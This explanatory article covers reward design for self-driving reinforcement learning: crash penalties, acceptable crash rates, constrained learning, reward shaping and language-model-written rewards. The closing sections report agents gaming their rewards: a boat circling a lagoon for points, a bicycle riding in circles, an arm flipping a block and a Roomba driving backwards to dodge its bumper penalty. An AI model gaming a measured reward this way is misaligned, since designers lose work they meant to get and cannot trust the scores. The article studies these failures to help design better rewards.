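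Sometimes nearly the whole penalty for a crash is hidden in the reward the agent loses because the drive ends. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage. For a one-kilometre route, they estimate a return of 1,003 points for arriving and 501 for crashing halfway. Of the 502-point difference, 500 points come from the half of the route the car never drove, and 2 from being in the wrong lane when it crashed. If the simulator let cars drive on after a collision, this reward would hardly discourage collisions.

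Ending the episode when the agent crashes can also encourage crashing. Many designers subtract a little reward at every step so that the agent finishes quickly. If each step subtracts c points and n steps remain, an agent that stands still until the end loses c × n points, while one that crashes now loses only the crash penalty, C. An agent that has not yet found a way to earn points does better by crashing whenever C is smaller than c × n.

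A 2019 reward for driving through a roundabout in CARLA subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, with a time limit of 50 seconds, so a car that never moves loses 50 points. A collision subtracts 10 points, plus 1 more if the car leaves its lane. The reward also adds up to 5 points per step for speed, so a competent driver gains far more by driving on. A beginner that has not discovered this would lose less by hitting something straight away than by waiting out the time limit.

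A 2018 reward function for crossing junctions with a blocked view makes crashing worse than waiting until time runs out. The car loses 0.01 points per step and the time limit is 100 steps, so it loses at most 1 point by waiting, compared with 10 for a collision. The step penalty still affects how much risk the car should take, because it lowers the score for staying parked.

### Eight checks for a reward

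Knox and colleagues at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of them closely, with help from the papers' authors. They then proposed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward, most of which don't require training an agent.

| Check | What counts as a failure | What the survey found |
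|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the lane centre, without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same | At least 13 of 19 papers reward such behaviour |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips differently from how people would | 7 of 9 rewards prefer a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate people would reject | All 9 rewards fail |
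| Loopholes | The agent learns bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant catastrophes, but some subtler limits |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passengers' comfort | A warning sign, with no count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as a collision and its repair bill | A warning sign, with no count |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the trained agent looks right | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
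| Incomplete description | A paper omits the reward, the discount factor, the step length or the rules for ending an episode | Only 1 of 10 papers gives them all |

A reward that fails one of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing one of the others is only a warning. Trial and error is on the list because a reward that suits one algorithm after a short training run may have unexpected effects with another algorithm or a longer run. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping reward, or when watching the agent has changed the designer's view of good driving.

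To check preference order, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. The table gives their estimates of each car's return, the undiscounted sum of its rewards, under the nine reward functions that allow the comparison.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
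|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, original CARLA reward (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing in a video game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Highway driving (2019) | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a motion planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| End-to-end city driving (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
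| Junctions with a blocked view (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through crowds, LeTS-Drive (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the last two rewards score the parked car higher than the crash. Most of the others give points for speed or distance, so half a trip earns about half the reward even if it ends in a crash, and the collision penalty is tiny by comparison. CIRL subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, but a car at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so it recovers that penalty in less than a fifth of a second. In the end-to-end reward from 2020, a collision subtracts 1 point, which a car driving at the desired speed earns back in a tenth of a second.

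These returns depend on assumptions about speed and route length, which is often set at one kilometre. Different assumptions would change the returns, but the gaps between them are so large that few of the rankings would change. The racing reward is a special case because crashes in a video game don't hurt anyone.

Rewarding distance causes a related problem even without a crash. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before starting. A reward proportional to progress gives both taxis the same average score, though most passengers would prefer the second.

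### How much risk a reward accepts

The two rewards that rank the parked car above the crash may still accept far too many crashes. The check for risk tolerance finds the crash rate at which a reward makes driving and parking equally good. Let G be the return of a trip, and q the probability of arriving. The indifference point is the value of q at which

G(park) = q × G(arrive) + (1 − q) × G(crash)

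which gives

q = [G(park) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(crash)]

If the car arrives with a higher probability than this, the reward favours driving. To make q easier to compare with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it into kilometres per collision:

kilometres per collision = (q / (1 − q) + 0.5) × route length

The fraction q/(1 − q) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half of the route driven before the crash.

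For the junction reward, parking returns −1, crashing −10.1 and arriving 0.8, so driving and parking have equal expected returns when the probability of arriving, q, is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore has the higher expected return even if the car crashes on 16 per cent of its crossings. Without the step cost, parking would return 0, crashing −10 and arriving 1, and the threshold would be a crash rate of 1/11, about 9 per cent. The step cost nearly doubles the crash rate at which driving is still worth more than parking. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so with the step cost the two options are equal at one collision per 0.11 kilometres.

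LeTS-Drive has the strictest of the nine rewards. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, which comes to about 2,300 points at the car's average speed of 1.35 m/s. The indifference point is a q of 0.9617, or one collision per 1.02 kilometres. (The paper's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the whole part of the penalty that depends on speed, but the published q matches a return of about −2,342.)

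Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States, where drivers aged 16 and 17 crash more often per kilometre than any other age group. For a drunk driver of that age, they multiplied the risk by 37, an estimate for a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08 per cent, which gives roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash. None of the nine rewards sets a stricter safety standard than that. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable.

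The comparison exaggerates the gap for two reasons. The police figures leave out many minor collisions, as they did in the comparison with Gigaflow's cars. The routes are also only 20 and 40 metres long and consist of junctions, bends and crowds, where human drivers crash more often per kilometre than on a motorway. These differences could plausibly account for a factor of tens or hundreds, but probably not for 2,000. Under the other seven rewards, an agent would accept a guaranteed crash.

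If the reward is 1 for finishing the route, −C for a collision and 0 otherwise, driving earns more than parking once the car averages more than (C + 0.5) × route length per collision. With a penalty of 1, as in the minimal reward that Cornelisse and colleagues use, that is one and a half routes. For the threshold to match the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash on 10-kilometre trips, C would have to be about 83,000.

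Gigaflow suggests that a lenient reward need not produce a dangerous driver. Its cars lose at most 4 points for a collision at 36 km/h, as many as they earn for reaching four waypoints, yet the trained cars drove about 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. The check only compares driving with parking, while a good learning algorithm continues to improve how the car drives. If the car can avoid collisions with little loss of time or comfort, even a small penalty can make avoiding them the higher-scoring choice. The check is more informative when safety and progress conflict, or when the car never learns to drive very well. In those cases, a lenient reward favours driving where most people would want the car to stop.

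### Raising the penalty as the driver improves

One reason to keep crash penalties low is that a heavy penalty can leave an agent stuck at not moving early in training. Knox and colleagues accept this, but reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well or change the penalty during training.

The drive-or-park formula shows how such a schedule could work. Driving pays as long as C is below (1 − p)/p, so the largest penalty that a learner can bear depends on its current crash rate:

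| Crash rate | Largest C at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 |

A designer could start with C at 0.5 and raise it as the car improves, always staying below the limit in the right-hand column. Knox and colleagues propose, but do not test, setting the final weight first, at a level that reflects the risk people would accept in the real world, and using lower weights temporarily to help the agent learn. Once the weight reaches its final value, the agent is maximising the intended reward.

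The designer still needs a final value, and one option is to express every outcome in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure that government agencies use to weigh small changes in the risk of death against other costs. If a trip is worth $20, a fatal crash would count 580,000 times as much as an arrival. Knox and colleagues were surprised by how many outcomes of driving already have a price, but knew of no one who had trained a car this way. The weight would have to vary with the severity of the crash, and the prices are open to dispute.

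### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

In constrained learning, the designer decides how many crashes are acceptable and an algorithm sets the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a 2019 announcement of a set of test environments, explains this with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance. If the trips pay well enough, the car can profit despite many collisions. In constrained learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the agent meets it (quoted in VentureBeat, 2019).

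The agent then receives two numbers at each step, a reward and a separate cost. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With J for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c for its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. If a simulated world is small and the designer knows exactly how it works, a linear program can find the best policy directly. A car that has to learn from experience needs another approach, and the usual one combines the two totals into a single quantity called the Lagrangian:

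L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that if λ stays fixed, maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, where r is the reward for a step and c is its cost. If c is 1 for a crash, λ has the same role as the crash penalty C.

After each round of driving, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts the price:

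λ becomes max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

Here η (eta) is a step size. If the cost is 60, the limit is 25 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, but never below 0, since a negative price would reward the agent for crashing. An imagined run could go like this:

| Round | Measured cost | Change in λ | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
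| 2 | 45 | +0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 32 | +0.07 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 19 | −0.06 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 22 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 27 | +0.02 | 0.55 |

The cost reaches the limit in round 4 but keeps falling. λ rose for as long as the cost was above the limit, and the policy takes time to respond to changes in λ, so by round 4 λ is higher than it needs to be. Once λ has come down again, the cost drifts back over the limit. A heating system with a slow radiator overshoots in the same way. Some algorithms reduce the swings with a PID controller, a standard engineering device that also responds to how far the cost currently is from the limit and how fast that gap is changing.

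Because λ usually starts low, a beginner can practise while the penalty for crashing is small, as in a schedule of rising penalties. But λ can rise too high before the driver has improved. With a limit of 0.05 crashes per trip and η at 0.1, λ rises by 0.055 per round if the beginner makes no progress and keeps crashing on 60 per cent of trips. It passes 0.67 in the thirteenth round, after which parking is better than driving. A parked car has no crashes, so λ then falls, but only by 0.005 per round. The algorithm can therefore get a parked agent to drive again, which a fixed penalty cannot do, but it takes much longer to do this than it took to make the agent park.

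Constrained learning may end up with much the same policy as an ordinary reward with the right penalty, but nobody has to know that penalty in advance. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of reward and cost needs tuning and doesn't guarantee that the agent respects the limit. An acceptable number of collisions is also much easier to discuss with a regulator or a passenger than the value of λ.

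The best policy under a crash limit may have to mix different kinds of behaviour at random. Suppose the lowest crash rate a car can achieve when driving is 10 per cent of trips, and the limit is 5 per cent. The car can meet the limit by driving on a randomly chosen half of its trips and staying parked on the rest. This happens at a crash penalty of λ = 9, where driving and staying parked are equally good.

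The designer still has to define what the limit applies to, and a limit can't make up for a bad definition. VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools* quotes a critic who points out that a car with a constraint against collisions could still drive two centimetres away from other cars. The designer can add constraints to forbid specific behaviours like this, but has to think of each behaviour first.

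### Robots measured against a limit of 25

Safety Gym made it easier to compare constrained-learning algorithms. It provides environments where a simulated robot moves through a cluttered space to reach a goal, press a button or push an object. Its paper, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed constrained learning as the standard way to define safe exploration. It argued that training would move out of simulation because simulators would struggle to reproduce the complexity of the real world, especially people's interactions with AI, and that accidents during learning would then matter more.

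Safety Gymnasium is a later set of environments of the same kind, and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) used its Goal and Button tasks. A robot senses goals and hazards through simulated lidar. It gains reward by moving towards the goal and loses it by moving away, and it incurs cost by entering hazardous areas or touching certain moving objects. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit on its expected total cost is 25.

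This limit is much looser than anyone would want for a car. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a robot can spend 25 steps of every episode in a hazardous area and still comply. At ten steps per second, that would be two and a half seconds of danger in every 100 seconds of driving. The benchmark can show whether an algorithm keeps to a set limit, but not whether it can make accidents rare.

Hazra and colleagues compared their own algorithm, IP3O, with ordinary PPO and eight constrained methods. They wanted to improve on algorithms that penalise an agent only after it has exceeded the limit. With such a method, the agent has no reason to keep a margin, and the sudden change at the limit can make learning unstable. IP3O adds a term to what the agent minimises that depends on x, the estimated amount by which the policy exceeds the limit:

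- If x is 0 or more, the term equals x, so it acts as a penalty.
- If x is negative, the term is α × (e^(x/α) − 1), which is also negative and so acts as a small bonus for staying below the limit.

The setting α caps the bonus. With α at 0.5, being 0.5 below the limit earns a bonus of 0.32, and being 2 below it earns only 0.49. This gives the agent a reason to keep some distance from the limit but little reason to go much further. A bonus that kept growing could outweigh the reward for the task and produce another version of the frozen agent. Hazra and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a rock across a pond and takes such a wide detour around the water that it never gets there.

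On Safety Gymnasium, two of the older methods, PCPO and IPO, earned more reward than the others but broke the limit. IP3O earned competitive or higher rewards but also often exceeded the limit, because Hazra and colleagues had set α to only 0.1 for these tasks.

They also tested the algorithms on simulated robots that have to run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit, again with a cost limit of 25 and with α at 0.5. IP3O stayed within the limit. Two other methods, PCPO and FOCOPS, earned higher rewards with the four-legged Ant and with HalfCheetah but failed to find a policy that complied. In a third group of tasks, in which balls and cars move near boundaries or gather objects, α was 1. IP3O complied best overall in these tasks, though it slightly exceeded the limit in one and earned somewhat less reward. Most of the other methods had trouble finding a consistently safe policy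 because their training oscillated near the limit.

Even in 2025, simulated robots did not routinely keep their average cost below a generous limit. IP3O did best where its designers had chosen a higher α. When they lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1 on two of the running robots, reward rose and violations became frequent, while values above 0.5 improved safety little further. The agent's caution therefore still depends on a number set by hand, although a limit was meant to make such tuning unnecessary. Similarly, the algorithm's theoretical guarantee holds only if the penalty factor is at least as large as the best value of λ, which nobody knows before training.

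Hazra and colleagues also applied a version of IP3O to several cars at once in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Over 2,000 training episodes, it reached about the same total reward as two existing methods. They treated reward as the main objective in this test, so the results provide little evidence of how well constrained learning prevents collisions between cars.

### What an average leaves out

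A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many episodes. If each step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost, a robot that incurs no cost in 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a hazard has an average cost of 25. A robot that touches a hazard for 25 steps in every episode has the same average. The two count as equally safe under the limit, although the first has had one disastrous episode and the second may only have brushed the edges of hazards.

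Discounting can distort the average further, because in the standard definition later costs count for less, just as later rewards do. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash after 20 seconds adds only about 0.13 to the discounted cost. A policy could therefore meet a limit of 0.05 while crashing on more than a third of its trips, if every crash came at least 20 seconds into the trip. A designer who wants to limit the number of crashes has to count them without discounting, or with a γ very close to 1.

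Kushwaha and colleagues describe stricter kinds of limit:

- A limit on the probability of failure counts at most one failure per episode, so a policy with a limit of 1 in 1,000 may fail on one trip in 1,000.
- A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) applies to the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent of episodes. For the robot with one disaster in 40 episodes, that average is 500, far above 25.
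- An instantaneous constraint must hold at every step, for example that the distance to the nearest car never falls below a set minimum.

The first two still allow some failures, and all of them are hard for an agent to satisfy while it is learning. The multiplier method, in particular, responds to violations after they happen. In the first round of the imagined run, λ was 0, so the agent had no reason to avoid cost. λ rose only because the measured cost was 60, and the agent went over the limit again in the next two rounds. In a simulator these violations waste some computing time, but with a real robot each one would be a real collision.

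Comparisons between algorithms can hide how long violations lasted during training if they report only the reward and cost of the finished policy. Two algorithms may both end at a cost of 25, one after a short period of violations and the other after a very long one. Averaging the cost over all of training would reveal the difference.

An agent can learn from its reward to respect an instantaneous constraint, one that must hold at every step, if any violation ends the episode with a heavy penalty. But like the crash penalty, this can teach an agent early in training to stay still, and the agent has to violate the constraint before it can learn from the penalty. Many methods therefore enforce such constraints with a component outside the policy that checks each action before the car or robot carries it out.

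## Intermediate rewards that speed up learning

Crash penalties and cost limits teach an agent what to avoid. Early in training, the agent crashes often, so it gets plenty of this feedback. But it hardly ever reaches its destination, so a reward for arriving gives it almost nothing to learn from.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle from only a penalty for falling over. At each step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. The agent needed about 500 falls on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. It could learn from every failed ride because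 each one ended with a penalty.

By contrast, a car may rarely reach a destination by chance. Suppose it passes ten junctions, each with three exits, only one of which is correct. If it picks exits at random, it arrives on about one trip in 59,000. If arriving earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, every other trip has a return of 0, whether the car took nine correct turns or none.

Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre among the most common terms. Other terms penalise jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) or driving close to obstacles, and some papers give a small bonus for every step without a collision. A typical mixture, used in *Ethics-Aware Safe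 Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), gives 25 points for arriving, subtracts 15 for leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle. Smaller terms along the way cover speed, forward progress and jerk.

Shaping can also warn the agent before a crash. *LA-RL* (2025), a paper on highway driving, argues that a reward for speed plus a penalty for collisions can make the agent explore erratically until it hits something, or drive too cautiously. Its reward adds a penalty for being close to another vehicle and a term for time to collision, which is roughly the number of seconds until two vehicles touch if neither changes speed.

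### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, also wanted the agent to ride the bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) university lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

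Suppose the agent gets 1 point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. A loop that takes it 5 metres closer and then 5 metres back earns 5 points per lap. If the goal is 100 metres away, riding straight there earns 100 points and ends the ride, while 21 laps earn 105. Even with a bonus of 1,000 points for arriving, circling would earn more after 221 laps. An algorithm that learns to circle is working correctly, because circling earns more. Krakovna and colleagues list badly designed shaping among the causes of specification gaming.

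The obvious fix is to subtract 1 point for every metre the bicycle moves away, so that a lap earns 5 − 5 = 0.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this repair. The designer chooses a potential function Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every state. For the bicycle, Φ could be how many metres closer to the goal it is than at the start. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

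F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a ride of T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

With γ = 1, each potential between the first and the last appears in the sum twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving only Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Any loop starts and ends in the same state, so its sum is exactly zero.

With γ = 1, the theorem also requires the potential to be 0 once the ride is over. The agent therefore pays back at the end whatever it has collected on the way:

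| Ride, with the goal 100 m away | Reward for approach only | Potential-based reward on the way | Correction at the end | Potential-based total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | +100 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| 30 laps of the 5 m loop | +150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight for 50 m, then a fall | +50 | +50 | −50 | 0 |

All three rides have the same total in the last column, so only the original reward can make one better than another, and the best policy stays the same. More generally, Klassen shows that the potential lowers the value of a state s by Φ(s) for every policy. Every action available in that state loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. If the designer forgets the correction at the end, the bicycle keeps 50 points for falling over halfway.

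A reward that always adds up to zero can still speed up learning because it arrives earlier. The agent gets a positive reward for the first metre in the right direction, before it has ever reached the goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding these rewards produces the same updates as leaving them out and using the potential as the agent's initial value estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the value function, and a perfect guess would leave no values to learn. In one test grid world, the agent loses 1 point per step and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the return from each square.

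They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Many driving rewards are of this kind. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* says that these reward the agent for being in a good state, while potential-based rewards reward it for moving to a better one. At ten steps per second, a car that gets 0.1 points per step for being in the middle of its lane can park there and collect 60 points a minute. With a potential-based lane reward and γ = 1, it would gain points while moving back to the middle and none for standing there.

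Potential-based shaping is limited as a safety tool because it preserves the best policy of the original reward even if that reward is bad. No potential function would correct the rewards that Knox and colleagues found to rank a crash above staying parked. A potential-based term also cannot add a goal that the original reward leaves out. If the original reward ignores lanes, a potential-based lane term may help an agent steer early in training, but the best policy will still ignore lanes.

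The theorem also applies only to the policies themselves, not to what happens while the agent learns them. A bicycle rewarded for every metre of progress may fall as often as before, and a car rewarded the same way may drive faster towards a wall it has not yet learned to avoid. An algorithm that gets stuck in a local optimum may never reach the best policy.

### One main term or many

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue that driving rewards have become too complicated. Early researchers rewarded speed and ended the episode after any infraction, which worked on empty roads. With other cars present, this seemed to give the agent too little to learn from, so later researchers added a reward at every step for matching a target speed, position and direction computed by hand-written rules. The agent learns faster this way, but it also earns reward for following the rules even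 where they are wrong.

Roach, a widely used PPO driver for CARLA, has a reward of this kind. At a red light the desired speed is 0, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward. CARLA's lights are red for a long time and green only briefly, and some agents learned to sit through the green phase and wait for the next red one. Many later stopped doing this but still slowed down when approaching a green light.

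CaRL's reward has one source of points, route completion, which adds up to 100 over the whole route. At each step, the car receives

reward = percentage of the route completed in this step × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each factor p is 1 if the car is driving properly and lower if it is not. T is a small penalty when the episode ends badly. These are the rules for CARLA:

| What the car does | Effect |
|---|---|
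| Collides or runs a red light | Episode ends, T = 1 |
| Leaves the road, runs a stop sign, strays over 30 m from its route or stands still for over 90 seconds | Episode ends, T = 0 |
| Drives on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | Factor 0 |
| Drives away from the lane centre | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeds | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
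| Is less than a second from a predicted collision | Factor 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Accelerates or turns too harshly | Factor as low as 0.5 for the next 500 steps |

On a one-kilometre route, a car at 10 m/s covers 0.1 per cent of the route in a tenth of a second and earns 0.1 points. If it is halfway between the lane centre and the marking, the points are multiplied by 0.5, and if it is also 2 km/h too fast, they are multiplied by 0.75, which leaves 0.0375. A parked car earns nothing, however well it is positioned, because these factors can only reduce the points for progress.

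This reward has five factors and six ways to end an episode, so it is hardly a single-term reward. It also covers comfort and lane position. Jaeger and colleagues found that without the lane-centre factor, the car still learns to drive but ignores the lanes. They therefore disagree with other designers mostly about whether to add the terms or multiply them.

The reward also fails one of Knox and colleagues' checks. Without discounting, a car that drives perfectly and crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty T small so that a beginner doesn't lose points by starting to drive.

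They compared the two rewards on a CARLA benchmark with 36 routes, each with several dangerous situations. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. Each figure is an average over five training runs. A mini-batch is the group of steps from which PPO computes one update.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 steps | Mini-batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
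| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The detailed reward was clearly better with small mini-batches. With large ones, the Roach agent got stuck on many routes in a policy of not driving, which scored well on position and direction. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but not to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that a larger mini-batch reduces the randomness that would otherwise have helped the agent escape such a policy.

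The best CaRL result is only 4 points above the best Roach result, a smaller gap than the variation between Roach's training runs. The stronger argument for the simple reward is that it works with large mini-batches, which let many simulators run in parallel. CaRL reached a driving score of 64 when trained for 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, compared with 31 for a version trained for 10 million steps. Roach scored 22 in the final comparison, but it had far less training and used older settings, so the reward explains only part of its gap with CaRL. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver, scored 73, helped by advance information about which dangerous situation was coming.

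The simple reward had to be changed for nuPlan, the benchmark of short recorded scenes. Each scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that had finished could no longer lose points by crashing. The agents drove aggressively to make quick progress. Jaeger and colleagues added a small bonus for every step the car survived, and CaRL then scored 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car.

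Their appendix contains the best evidence against their position. They trained another nuPlan agent with a reward that added the terms for speed, comfort and time to collision to route completion instead of multiplying them. It scored 93.1, though it had twice as much training. The same kind of reward made driving worse in CARLA, where a car could earn most of the reward from those terms by standing still. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it can't avoid driving. Gigaflow, which also adds its terms, did slightly better on the same nuPlan test after a thousand times as many training steps.

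A designer who adds terms should therefore check how much reward a parked car would get from them. Whether to add terms may also depend on the algorithm. PPO sums rewards over many steps, which may make up for the lack of intermediate rewards. Jaeger and colleagues did not test methods that learn mainly from predictions one step ahead, but think these may have more trouble with a simple reward.

### Rewards written by language models

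Since choosing terms and weights takes so much trial and error, some researchers use language models to do it. *AED* (2025) describes Eureka, an influential system in which a language model reads the simulator's source code and writes a reward function as a program. The model then revises the program based on how well the trained agent does on a simple, human-designed reward. *LearningFlow* (2025) applies a similar loop to urban driving, where the language models receive the agent's success, collision and timeout rates.

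Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, wanted to manage without any such score. Their system trains cars for a racing video game from a written description of the task. Each round has several steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes a number of reward functions. Each is a weighted sum of components, and the model also chooses the weights.
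2. The system runs each function on random states and actions. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. A filter compares each function with earlier judgements about which of two drives was better. A function that agrees with 8 out of 10 judgements scores (2 × 8 − 10)/10 = 0.6, and only the highest-scoring functions go on to training. In the first round there are no judgements yet.
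4. After training, a second model, GPT-4.1, compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and the system keeps the best one.
5. A person describes what is still wrong with that agent, and the next round begins.

Ma and colleagues report that the resulting cars were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long time. The ten most common components in 200 model-generated rewards included safety terms for avoiding collisions and staying within the track.

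But a reward can include a collision term that has almost no effect, like the tiny penalty for hitting a pedestrian in the human-written CIRL reward. The racing system's checks test whether the code runs and whether the driving looks good, but none of them calculates how many crashes a reward would tolerate. The process is therefore still trial and error, though a language model now does most of it.

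Results were much worse in a test on simulated city traffic. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that two methods using reward code written by language models had high collision rates throughout training, 0.767 and 0.930, and concludes that such code cannot reliably encode safe driving in mixed traffic. That conclusion is broad for a test of two methods, and the paper proposes a competing method. The average collision speeds were also only about 0.5 km/h, so the agents may not have learned to drive properly at all, and the results don't show whether a missing or weak safety term caused the collisions.

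## Earning the reward without behaving safely

The bicycle agent rode in circles because doing so earned reward. Even with sensible weights and careful shaping, an agent may find behaviour that scores well but is useless or dangerous. It exploits a difference between what the designer wants and what the training setup measures. That difference can come from a badly chosen measure, a sensor that misses part of what it should detect, or a simulator that miscalculates what happens.

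The best-known examples of specification gaming are several years old, and some involve methods other than reinforcement learning. They are still useful because it is easy to see what went wrong in each.

### The boat that never finished the race

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

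OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could drive in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored about 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

The score was a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the real goal and usually rises with progress toward it. Finishing the course normally could not have earned as many points. The fires and collisions can't have reduced the score much, if at all.

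A hobbyist had a similar problem when training a real robot to steer from camera images. According to *Problem and Setup*, the hobbyist's account, the robot first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could have done forever with enough space. The robot moved at a fixed speed and evidently didn't have to get anywhere. The hobbyist accepted that circling was correct under the reward as stated, and added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight.

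A reward for the final result can also be a poor proxy. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it, which raised the bottom face. To prevent this, the designer would also have to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face and that the red block be lined up with the blue one. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions because a person wouldn't think of flipping the block.

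### Collisions the bumper cannot feel

A penalty for collisions discourages only the collisions that the agent's sensors detect. In a much-repeated story, a hobbyist connected a learning program to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and penalised it whenever the front bumper registered a collision. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper at the back.

This is an anecdote rather than a documented experiment, but the hardware makes it plausible. One of the Roomba's designers explains in Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot* that the robot detects collisions through switches on its front bumper. The factory program drives the robot forward until a switch closes, when another behaviour takes over. A front bumper is enough for a robot that normally drives forward, but not for one whose learning program can choose the direction.

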